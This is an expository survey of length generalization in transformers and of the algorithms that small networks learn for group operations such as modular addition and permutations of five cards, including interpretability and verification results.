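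A causal model can compute exact positions. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) gives a construction for texts that begin with a special start token. One head gives equal scores to all visible tokens, so at position t each gets a weight of 1/t. The head copies a 1 from the start token and a 0 from every other token, so its output is 1/t. The next MLP can turn 1/t into t. A later head can use the query (1, −t) at position t and the key (j, 1) at position j. Their dot product is j − t, which is a relative encoding.

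This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. However, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, could read positions from the activations of trained NoPE models. They conjecture that the models infer how many tokens precede each one. A causal model with a relative encoding can similarly recover positions from the start token. Relative encoding therefore applies the same attention-scoring rule at every position, but the network can still learn a special rule for position 7.

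### Gradient descent on a shift-symmetric task

Sabbaghi and colleagues proved that, on one simple task, gradient descent generalizes to new positions with a relative encoding but not with an absolute one. The task has n positions arranged in a ring. Each input supplies a random number uᵢ, and the correct output combines it with the numbers on either side:

yᵢ = a·uᵢ + b·(uᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ₊₁).

Shifting the inputs round the ring shifts the outputs with them. In training only the first few positions hold numbers and the rest hold zeros, while test inputs fill the whole ring. The model is a one-layer transformer without the step that converts scores into weights, simplified so that attention depends only on position:

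ŷᵢ = Σ (pᵢ · pⱼ) uⱼ, summed over all j.

To be right everywhere, the model needs pᵢ · pᵢ = a for every label i, pᵢ · pⱼ = b when i and j are neighbouring labels, and pᵢ · pⱼ = 0 for all other pairs. Training uses unlimited data and a very small weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero.

With absolute labels, the positions that held only zeros get no gradient, so weight decay shrinks their labels to zero and the model outputs zero there. Its squared error is a² + 2b², as large as if it had learned nothing.

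Data augmentation can train every label but still leaves errors at test time. Shifting every training example round the ring, with zeros elsewhere, uses every position. But two positions further apart than the window of numbers are never filled at the same time during training, so the product of their labels never affects the training loss. At test time all positions are filled, and each of these products adds an error.

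Sabbaghi and colleagues solved the training dynamics of this case for b = 0 and a window of a single position. Let A₀ be the squared length of a label and Aⱼ the product of two labels j places apart. Then

dA₀/dt = 8(a − A₀)A₀ and dAⱼ/dt = 8(a − A₀)Aⱼ.

Both quantities change at the same relative rate, so their ratio stays constant. Training stretches each label until its squared length is a, but it doesn't change the angles between labels. These angles should be 90 degrees, but they keep their random initial values. In d dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between two random vectors averages 1/d, so the error at each position is about a²(n − 1)/d. With 51 positions and 200 dimensions, the error is about a quarter of the variance of the correct answer.

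The relative model replaces the products with one number for each distance:

ŷᵢ = Σ c(i − j) uⱼ.

Gradient descent brings c(0) to a, c(1) and c(−1) to b, and the coefficients for other distances within the training window to zero. Coefficients for longer distances get no gradient, but weight decay brings them to zero too. Zero happens to be the correct value, so the test error is zero. If the outputs depended on inputs further away than the training window, the relative model would fail as well.

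The claim in the paper's abstract that explicit structure is "necessary" for generalization is broader than the proof. The error from augmentation becomes small when the labels have many more dimensions than there are positions, and the solved case has only one filled position. However, an experiment with 51 positions, a window of ten, and b included showed the same pattern. All three models reached zero training loss, but only the relative one was accurate on full inputs. Sabbaghi and colleagues also report this contrast in experiments on addition.

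### Testing a head at a longer length

*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (Han, Chai and Wang, 2026) determines which combinations of task and positional encoding let a single head generalize to longer inputs. It studies a causal head whose scores depend only on position. A task assigns each position a target, and the head solves the task if the target always gets strictly the highest score.

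The previous-token head, in which position i should attend to position i − 1, is a simple example. Under a relative encoding, the score between positions i and j is a function κ(i − j) of their distance, and the head solves the task if κ is highest at distance 1. Han and colleagues fit the head's weights at a training length, say 20 tokens, then use the same weights to compute the scores for a longer input, say 60 tokens. α is the fraction of the new positions at which the target gets the highest score. Since κ still peaks at distance 1, every new position attends to the one before it (position 45 attends to position 44, for example), so α = 1.

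Han and colleagues prove that a head generalizes exactly to the longer input if it solves the task at the training length and α = 1. The head is correct at the new positions by the definition of α. It is also correct at the old positions because each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so the scores for position 12, for example, are the same in an input of 60 tokens as in one of 20. They call this theorem elementary. It is useful because computing α requires fitting only the positional weights of one head, without training a transformer.

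A second theorem characterizes when relative encodings succeed. Suppose κ has a single highest value, at distance c. Every position with at least c predecessors then attends exactly c places back, however long the input is. As inputs grow, α approaches 1 for some such head exactly when two conditions hold:

- The task requires the same distance at all but a vanishing fraction of the new positions.
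- The encoding can produce a head that peaks at this distance and also solves the task at the training length.

Copying fails the first condition. If the second half of an input must repeat the first, the head has to attend 10 places back at length 20 but 30 places back at length 60. In ordinary addition, the distance between matching digits also grows with the length of the numbers. Sabbaghi and colleagues kept this distance constant by padding their numbers to a fixed width. A single ALiBi head fails the second condition even when the target is the previous token, because its score changes linearly with distance and so is always highest at one end of the range, never at distance 1.

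Absolute encodings can do better when the target is at a fixed position rather than a fixed distance. For example, if every position must attend to the first token, the distance to the target keeps growing. An absolute encoding that reuses its last trained label for all new positions reaches α = 1 on this task, while a rotary head's α falls from 0.80 at length 30 to 0.04 at length 512. Shift symmetry doesn't suit this task because the target stays in place when the attending position shifts. A relative head could still solve the task if its score kept rising with distance, because the first token is the farthest one that causal attention allows, but the fit at length 20 doesn't select such a head.

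Han and colleagues compared α with the accuracy of small one-layer, one-head transformers on 35 combinations of encoding and task. The six combinations that generalized all had α = 1, and the other 29 had an α of at most 0.36. A rule of thumb predicted the results about as well: relative encodings suit tasks that depend on fixed distances, and absolute encodings suit tasks that depend on fixed positions. The theory therefore mostly adds an explanation rather than better predictions.

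### Tasks that a counting program can solve

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers whole tasks and networks of any depth. It classifies tasks by whether a program in C-RASP, a small programming language, can solve them. Each line of a C-RASP program computes a count or a true-or-false value at every position. Information moves between positions only when a line counts how many positions so far meet some condition. An attention head can do the equivalent by attending equally to all visible positions, which gives the fraction that meet the condition.

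Huang and colleagues give a program that checks whether a string of a's and b's contains "ab". In slightly shortened form:

1. prev(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i with j = i − 1 and an a at j
2. ab(i) = true if there is a b at i and prev(i) ≥ 1
3. total(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i where ab(j) is true
4. Accept the string if total ≥ 1 at the last position.

For "bbaab", line 2 is true only at position 5, so the total there is 1 and the program accepts. Line 1 is a previous-token head. The program does not depend on the length of the string.

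The main theorem concerns an idealized learner. For each n, the learner considers the transformers that have room for n tokens and give the right output on every input of up to n/2 tokens. It picks one with nearly the lowest penalty for complexity, which covers depth, number of heads, numerical precision and the size of the weights. If a C-RASP program solves the task, and its positional conditions are limited to nearby positions or repeat with a fixed period, then from some n onwards every transformer the learner picks is right on all inputs of up to n tokens. The proof works because the penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some finite length, so once the training inputs are long enough to expose all these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

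Huang and colleagues study absolute encodings and NoPE, but they build shift symmetry into the learner. The learner can choose only transformers in which the combined effect of two position labels stays the same when both positions shift equally. Its penalty also discourages attention between positions too far apart to occur together in training. Unwanted products of this kind spoil the augmented model of Sabbaghi and colleagues, so the guarantee is consistent with that model's negative result.

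The framework predicts that transformers will generalize to longer inputs, even without a positional encoding, when deciding whether a string has more a's than b's or whether its brackets balance. With an encoding, they should also generalize when copying strings without repeated symbols. The framework gives no such guarantee for parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even), copying arbitrary strings or adding n-digit numbers. Parity cannot be expressed in C-RASP, even though reordering the input doesn't change the answer. The proof shows that, in the transformers the theorem covers, processing the second half of an input requires only about log N bits of information from the first N symbols, whereas copying an arbitrary string requires about N bits.

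Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on 17 regular languages, which are string patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. As predicted, the transformers generalized on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same split for training lengths of up to 200 and test lengths of up to 500.

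### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem guarantees that some training length is enough but gives no value for it. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derived bounds for models with one or two layers by showing that a short input can stand in for a long one. Suppose that a model's output depends only on the fraction of a's. A text of 10,000 tokens with 30% a's then gives the same output as a text of ten tokens with three a's. If two such models agree on all short inputs, they must also agree on long ones. For one-layer transformers whose encodings are local and periodic, a sufficient length is of the order of

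max(2^(m/γ), w²Δ⁷v⁶τ²/ε²).

Here m is the number of bits of precision, γ the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one, w a measure of the size of the weights, v the size of the vocabulary, τ the reach of the relative part of the encoding, and ε the permitted error. Δ is the period after which the absolute labels repeat. When Δ = 1, all positions share one label, so shifting the input does not change the labels. Doubling Δ multiplies the second term by 128. The real requirement may grow more slowly than this upper bound, but in experiments the error on long inputs rose with Δ. For two layers, the bound grows exponentially with the size of some of the weights.

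No general formula can give a sufficient training length if the answers must be exactly right. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that for C-RASP programs of depth two, the necessary training length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. An algorithm that computed a sufficient length could be used to decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can do that. This result is compatible with the two-layer bound, which only requires approximate agreement and depends on the weights. For transformers with fixed precision, Yang and colleagues found a computable bound that is exponential in the size of the program, and in the worst case no shorter training length is enough. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gets a polynomial bound by measuring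 strings in compressed form.

Longer training strings can also replace a large number of short ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied fixed-precision NoPE transformers of any depth that fit their training data perfectly. As the two networks read a string, a comparison between the learned network and the correct one can pass through at most H stages, and each random symbol has at least a 1 in s chance of moving it on, where s is the number of symbols in the alphabet. For M random training strings of length up to K, they bound the error on longer strings by

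constant / (M · q),

where q is the probability of at least H successes in K tries with a 1 in s chance each. With two symbols and H = 10, q is 1/1,024 for K = 10 and 0.59 for K = 20. Doubling the length therefore improves the bound as much as using 600 times as many strings. The values of H that Henry and colleagues can prove are far larger than 10, so the formula is more useful for comparing datasets than for choosing a length.

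### Content, depth and the choice of solution

Attention heads in real transformers use content as well as position, and models can generalize through content where position alone would fail. With ALiBi, the previous-token task has α = 0. Han and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head transformer with ALiBi on this task, and it reached only 18% accuracy at length 60. A two-layer model with four heads per layer reached 100%. They also tested an induction task, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. On that task α was zero for every encoding, but a two-layer ALiBi model reached 84%.

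C-RASP leaves out content-dependent attention, although the theorem of Huang and colleagues covers the basic induction task. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers that generalized on a chained induction task, which C-RASP classifies as hard.

Network depth also matters. The negative results of Han and colleagues apply to a single head, and they note that two heads can solve copying if one of them matches content. The theorem of Sabbaghi and colleagues covers one linear layer and is the only one of these results that follows gradient descent step by step. The proofs for deep networks replace training with an idealized choice among networks that fit the data.

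Fitting short inputs may not select weights that work at every length, even when the architecture permits them. Han and colleagues prove that, with a standard absolute encoding made of sine waves, some setting of the weights attends to the previous token at every length. But their fit at length 20 selects a different setting, whose α is 0.45 at length 60 and 0.34 at length 128.

We also learn less from the proofs about mechanisms than about answers. A relative encoding makes the positional part of a causal head easier to describe. At length 60, one curve with 60 values replaces a table of 1,830 scores, and the curve stays valid as the input grows. A C-RASP program is also a readable algorithm for its task. But Huang and colleagues' guarantee covers only the transformer's outputs, so a network that balances brackets correctly at every length may do it differently from the program.

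## The algorithms found in networks trained on group operations

Researchers have studied the algorithms networks learn most thoroughly in small networks trained on group operations. The input is a pair of elements from a group, and the correct output is their product, the single transformation equivalent to carrying out both, one after the other. Modular addition is one example. Each element is initially an arbitrary label, so the input doesn't encode that 5 is next to 6. With minor exceptions, the architecture doesn't impose the task's symmetries either, so any symmetry in the trained network came from training.

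### Adding angles

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113 had learned a Fourier algorithm. The algorithm has three steps, which are easier to follow on a twelve-hour clock, where each hour spans an angle of ω = 2π/12, or 30 degrees.

1. The network places each input on a circle, at the point (cos ωa, sin ωa). The number 10 lies at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 lies at 90 degrees, or (0, 1).
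2. It adds the two angles using trigonometric identities:
   cos(ω(a + b)) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb = 0.87
   sin(ω(a + b)) = sin ωa · cos ωb + cos ωa · sin ωb = 0.5
   This is the point at 30 degrees.
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)). The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

When there are many numbers, a single circle barely separates the correct answer from the closest wrong ones. Modulo 59, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.994. Networks therefore use several circles with different frequencies k, on which one step is an angle of 2πk/59. With k = 3, 17 and 44, the three scores add up to 3 for the correct answer and at most 1.94 for any other. Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their networks.

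The score depends only on a + b − c, so raising a by s and b by t moves the whole list of scores up by s + t places. This is the symmetry under independent shifts that puts all pairs in a single orbit, and here training produced it. Any network that gets every pair right has this symmetry in its answers, because the correct answers have it. The Fourier algorithm also has it in its scores, which accuracy alone doesn't guarantee.

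### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock and described a second, the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, which attention can do. When they replaced the learned attention in a one-layer transformer with constant attention, the network learned to add modulo 59 in a different way.

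The Pizza algorithm also starts with two points on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. For 10 and 3 on the twelve-number clock, the halfway point is (0.25, 0.067), which lies at 15 degrees, half the angle of the correct answer. The halfway points of other pairs that sum to 1 lie either at 15 degrees or directly opposite, at 195 degrees. Each answer therefore has its own line through the centre, surrounded by a pair of opposite pizza slices.

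To turn the half angle into the full one, the network needs only absolute values, which its neurons compute easily. The trick is that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. In the example, this approximation gives a direction of 27 degrees. The exact value is 30, but 27 is still closest to the answer 1. The score for c is approximately

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The first factor is zero when a and b lie on opposite sides. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same halfway point as 2 and 8, the centre, although their sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still error-prone. Several circles help because a pair that is nearly opposite on one may not be on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the Pizza network to a single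 circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a network with learned attention still reached 100%. For single circles of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

They also mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the Pizza, and those with mostly learned attention tended to learn the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between the two. Wider networks needed a higher proportion of learned attention to switch to the Clock.

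However, these two algorithms cover only some of the networks that solved the task. About a third (34%) of the one-layer transformers stored the numbers on clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others stored them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks to later work.

### A common template

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share a given remainder are evenly spaced and form a coset, and the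 answer is the only number in both cosets.

The integers modulo a prime such as 59 have no useful cosets of this kind, but a neuron can respond to a similar set of inputs. For a neuron with frequency 17, raising the input by 7 moves it only 1/59 of the way round the neuron's circle, because 7 × 17 is 119, one more than a multiple of 59. If the neuron responds most strongly to 10, it responds almost as strongly to 3 and 17, and a little less to 55 and 24. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency raises the scores of a different approximate coset of answers, and only the correct answer is in all of them.

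Described this way, the algorithm resembles the bag of heuristics in Llama3-8B. But a single formula generates all of the algorithm's rules, so a few frequencies and phases describe hundreds of neurons.

The number of frequencies can also stay small. McCracken and colleagues proved that, modulo 59, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer scores more than 0.4 above every other. For a modulus a hundred times larger, eight are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew logarithmically with the modulus. In networks without attention, the researchers could replace every neuron's input with a fitted sum of waves and keep 100% accuracy. The template is broad because it leaves out how the neurons combine a and b, which is where the Clock and the Pizza are supposed to differ.

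In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined that step by plotting the values entering all the neurons of one frequency, for every pair of inputs. With both constant and learned attention, the points formed a flat disc, as the Pizza predicts, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. The same was true of a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock, as originally described, does not arise in practice. Zhong and colleagues had distinguished the two algorithms by their output scores and gradients, so the attention setting may still affect what happens after this step.

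How the two numbers enter the network made a larger difference. A network that first adds the vectors for a and b, and so has the swap symmetry built in because it can't distinguish a + b from b + a, also produced a disc. A network that receives the vectors side by side produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate. Its neurons as a group responded about equally to all pairs, while in the other networks the response depended on the distance between a and b. The network with the built-in swap symmetry therefore had less shift symmetry in its internal responses.

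### Matrices or cosets

In many groups, the order of the inputs matters. The usual test case is S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Swapping the first two cards and then moving the top card to the bottom gives a different result from doing them in the opposite order. Adding angles cannot reproduce this, since the sum is the same in either order.

Matrices can, because their products also depend on order. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each group element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), and it is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. For modular addition, the 2 × 2 rotation matrices are such representations, one for each frequency. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them and score each candidate c by

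trace(ρ(ab) · ρ(c)⁻¹),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For rotation matrices this is 2 cos(ω(a + b − c)), the Clock's score doubled. For the "standard" representation of S₅, which uses 4 × 4 matrices, it is the number of cards that ab and c put in the same place, minus one. The correct answer scores 4 and no other rearrangement scores more than 2.

They tested this on networks with one hidden layer. In their main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores: the standard representation and the "sign" representation, which records whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. When they removed the directions for the standard representation's ρ(ab) from the hidden layer, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Networks trained on seven different groups all fitted the account, but which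 representations they used, and how many, varied with the random starting weights.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. In their account, a neuron tests a simple fact about the result, such as whether the card in place 1 ends up in place 5. Suppose the neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. It takes the value of the place where the first rearrangement puts card 1, and subtracts the value of the place from which the second rearrangement moves a card to place 5. The difference is zero exactly when the two places are the same, which means that card 1 ends up in place 5. The neuron fires if the difference is positive, and the network can then rule out that card 1 ends up there. It does not fire if the difference is negative, so the network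 needs another neuron with the signs reversed to cover that case. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of starting and final place, identify the resulting rearrangement.

The set of rearrangements that move card 1 to place 5 is a coset. In 228 networks trained on rearrangements of five or six cards, more than 99% of the neurons concentrated somewhat on cosets, and most were almost constant within each coset. In 128 networks trained on S₅, Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that did not concentrate on cosets, and accuracy stayed the same in 126. They also found that replacing the neurons' activation function with the absolute value lowered the loss, as their account predicts, because the neurons no longer discard negative differences. They found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign representation.

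Much of the evidence could not distinguish between the two accounts because they predict similar scores. The number of cards that two rearrangements put in the same place equals the number of cosets that contain them both, and this number determines the trace for the standard representation.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations. The standard representation of S₅ acts on a four-dimensional space that contains five evenly spaced vectors. Each matrix reorders these vectors just as the corresponding rearrangement reorders the cards. Wu and colleagues call such a collection a ρ-set. For four cards, the ρ-set consists of the corners of a tetrahedron.

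Each neuron uses a pair of these vectors, b and b′, and a direction a that all the neurons in a circuit share. On the inputs x and y it computes

ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the card example, the five values from 4 to −4 are the lengths of the five vectors measured along a. A neuron of this form draws on one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues proved the converse too: any input function with both properties comes from a ρ-set.

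Neither earlier account had explained how the neurons fit together. If the circuit contains a neuron for every pair of vectors, the score of a candidate z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. The network is then equivariant in both inputs, so multiplying x by any element on the left, or y by any element on the right, transforms the scores in the corresponding way. This is the counterpart of independent shifts in modular addition, and training produced both. The need for every pair also explains why networks learn the standard four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another representation of the same dimension, which the earlier work had left unexplained. The other representation's smallest ρ-set has ten vectors, so a full circuit takes 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard one.

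### Explanations checked by proof

To measure how good an explanation is, Wu and colleagues also wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong.

The program first builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input pair, it then computes the correct answer's lead in the idealized network and a limit on how much the differences between the real and idealized networks could reduce that lead. If the lead is 10 and the differences can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right on that pair. The guaranteed accuracy is the fraction of pairs for which the lead exceeds the limit.

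Symmetry removes much of the computation. An idealized network that is equivariant in both inputs has the same lead on all 14,400 pairs, so the program can find it with a single run. Without an explanation, the program would have to run the real network on every pair. The computation for that grows with the cube of the group's size, compared with the square for the shorter proof.

A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee high accuracy with little computation. A vague one leaves many weights unexplained, and the guarantee has to allow for the worst case on those weights. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Checking every pair of group elements took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were almost perfectly accurate. Verification with the ρ-set explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guarantee was near 100% for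 about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Their version of the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network.

Inspection showed that 45 of the networks did not fit the ρ-set explanation. In some, the direction a differed between neurons, and in others, certain pairs of vectors were missing. For the 55 networks that did fit, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The method revealed failures of the explanation that inspecting single neurons would have missed, because the neurons in all 100 networks had both properties described earlier.

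A low guarantee is weaker evidence than a high one, because it can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the program makes needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Translating a verbal explanation into a program also involves judgement. Interventions, by contrast, can support an explanation that is wrong. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not fit, the results still supported that account.

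### Why training finds these features

Several studies from 2026 explain how training arrives at waves and representations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed networks with one hidden layer. From the start of training, frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one with the largest initial size and the best-aligned phases grows fastest. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequency dominates.

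At the end of training, each neuron weights its inputs by a wave with some phase φ and its outputs by a wave with phase 2φ. If the activation function is a square, the neuron contributes

(cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ))² · cos(ωc + 2φ)

to the score of c. This is a poor guide by itself, but the phases of neurons with the same frequency spread out evenly round the circle. Averaging over them cancels every term that still contains φ and leaves

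cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b − c)),

which is the Pizza's score with its first factor squared. Summing over all frequencies produces a peak at the correct answer and two false peaks, half as high, at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5, these are at 6 and 10. The network always answers correctly, but its scores don't have the full shift symmetry, since shifting 3 and 5 in opposite directions moves the false peaks and leaves the true one in place.

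This analysis starts from the waves, whereas *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives them from the training data. Early in training, weight changes depend mainly on how often each second input occurs with each answer, given the first input. If the first input is 3, the answer is always the second input shifted by 3. The table of these co-occurrences is therefore a shift, and the waves are the patterns that every shift leaves unchanged apart from a constant factor. As a result, each wave frequency grows almost independently of the others. In this derivation, the symmetry of the task reaches the weights through the data, not the architecture.

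The derivation assumes small starting weights and training on the complete table, and includes an estimate of the error when some pairs are missing. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on 80% of the pairs with a tenth of the labels replaced at random. Without weight decay, the networks memorized the training data and failed on new pairs. With moderate weight decay, they ignored the false labels and answered new pairs correctly. With too much, they learned nothing. A neuron survives only if its waves grow fast enough to overcome the shrinking caused by weight decay.

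He and colleagues prove that each neuron comes to use a single representation. For groups in which order matters, they also prove that the matrix describing how the neuron uses this representation shrinks to rank one, so two vectors are enough to specify it. The neurons in the ρ-set account have this form, but the proof doesn't show that the vectors it describes belong to a ρ-set. There is also no general way to predict which representations a network will use. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still discover this only after training.

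### Testing whether two networks share an interpretation

The disputes over Clock and Pizza, and over matrices and cosets, took years partly because researchers had no agreed test for whether two networks work the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require describing the algorithm first.

Their method makes variants of a network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. It then tests whether a variant's internal representations are more similar to those of the original network or a second network. If the two networks share an algorithm, both outcomes should be about equally common, and the pair scores near 1. If variants always resemble their own original more closely, the score is 0.

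Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known solutions, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The method also worked on language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier research had found one circuit for this in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

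Using the method requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so researchers still have to find the circuit first. The method also measures similarity only up to a linear transformation. Sun and Toneva's main experiments did not include group operations, but networks with constant and learned attention would be an obvious next test.

### Why groups are a favourable case

In these networks, learned symmetry and an interpretable mechanism often occur together because the symmetry narrows the useful features to a short list of waves or representations that mathematicians already knew. It also lets one computation represent thousands of inputs, which makes the proofs short. Marchetti and colleagues' theorem on invariant networks describes a similar link, but here the networks learn the symmetry during training.

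Networks that learn the task fit the explanation less consistently than the best examples suggest. Nearly half of the S₅ networks answered almost every pair correctly but did not fit it, and most of the transformers that learned modular addition did not use clean circles.

Group operations also have advantages that most tasks lack. The inputs are the group's elements, so transforming the two inputs independently can turn any pair into any other, and one rule can cover the whole task. The tables are small enough to check completely. Researchers also knew which solutions to look for. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) notes that earlier circuit studies used finite groups with familiar solutions, and studies an infinite group instead.

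Even a small change to the task removes some of these advantages. Multiplication modulo 6 is not a group operation on the numbers from 0 to 5, because 2 × 1 and 2 × 4 both give 2, so multiplying by 2 cannot be undone. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the representation account to moduli with no repeated prime factors, such as 6. The extended account must treat numbers differently according to the factors they share with the modulus, so a single orbit no longer covers the table.

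## Experiments that change the architecture on group operations

Because researchers know which algorithm networks learn for modular addition, they can build a feature of that algorithm into the architecture and see whether training finds the rest sooner. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, tried this with a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The training set was a random 30% of the pairs, and each version of the network trained from ten random starting points, or seeds. A standard transformer can take tens of thousands of epochs to grok this task. (An epoch is one pass through the training set, which here means one update of the weights.)

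### Normalizing to a sphere

At each position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, to which attention and the MLP add their outputs. Both the direction and the length of this vector can carry information. Most transformers normalize it with LayerNorm or RMSNorm, but these also multiply it by learned factors, so training can still use length. Yildirim instead divided the vector by its length before each component and after each addition, so its length is always 1 and only its direction can vary.

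A fully normalized version also fixed the length of the output weights. Each answer's score is then 10 times the cosine of an angle, so it can't exceed 10. If the correct answer has a cosine of 1 and the other 112 have a cosine of 0, the correct answer's probability is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 112) = 99.5%, and larger weights can't raise that probability. Ordinary networks can keep lowering their training loss by scaling up their scores, which Yildirim considers one cause of delayed generalization. The fully normalized version was trained without weight decay, and the other versions were trained with it.

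The table gives the mean epoch at which the networks generalized. All the addition runs succeeded. The last column is for S₅, the composition of rearrangements of five items.

| Version | Addition, learning rate 0.0001 | Addition, learning rate 0.0006 | S₅, learning rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 54,160 | 7,800 | 39,900 (8 of 10 seeds) |
| RMSNorm | 51,240 | 7,300 | 38,250 (8 of 10 seeds) |
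| Sphere | 2,480 | 820 | 0 of 10 seeds |
| Fully normalized sphere | 2,100 | 700 | 0 of 10 seeds |

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, accounts for a large part of these differences. Raising it sixfold made the LayerNorm network generalize seven times sooner with no change to the architecture. It also reduced the sphere's advantage over LayerNorm from a factor of 22 to 9.5. Yildirim tried only two rates on addition, so a better-tuned baseline might narrow the gap further. But the sphere clearly helped, since at the higher rate its slowest run took 1,200 epochs to generalize and the fastest LayerNorm run took 6,000.

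Yildirim used S₅ as a control, since the sphere should help there too if it simply made training easier. None of the networks learned S₅ within 100,000 epochs at the rates used for addition, so Yildirim raised the rate again. The sphere networks then fitted their training pairs perfectly but stayed near chance on new ones. Yildirim concludes that the sphere helps only when it matches the symmetry of the task, because the known solution to addition uses circles and the solutions to S₅ need more dimensions.

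### Whether the sphere is a symmetry

The sphere restricts the network's internal values in a way that happens to suit a known solution, but it does not build in a symmetry of addition. For most weights, the normalized network's answers to (a, b) and (a + 1, b) need not be related. The network can also still memorize, as the S₅ runs showed.

The spherical constraint also suits the known solution to S₅. The matrices that represent a finite group can always be chosen to preserve length. The five evenly spaced vectors that Wu and colleagues found in S₅ networks all have the same length, so they lie on a sphere in four dimensions, which fits easily in the 128 dimensions of Yildirim's residual stream. The shape of this solution therefore doesn't explain the failure on S₅.

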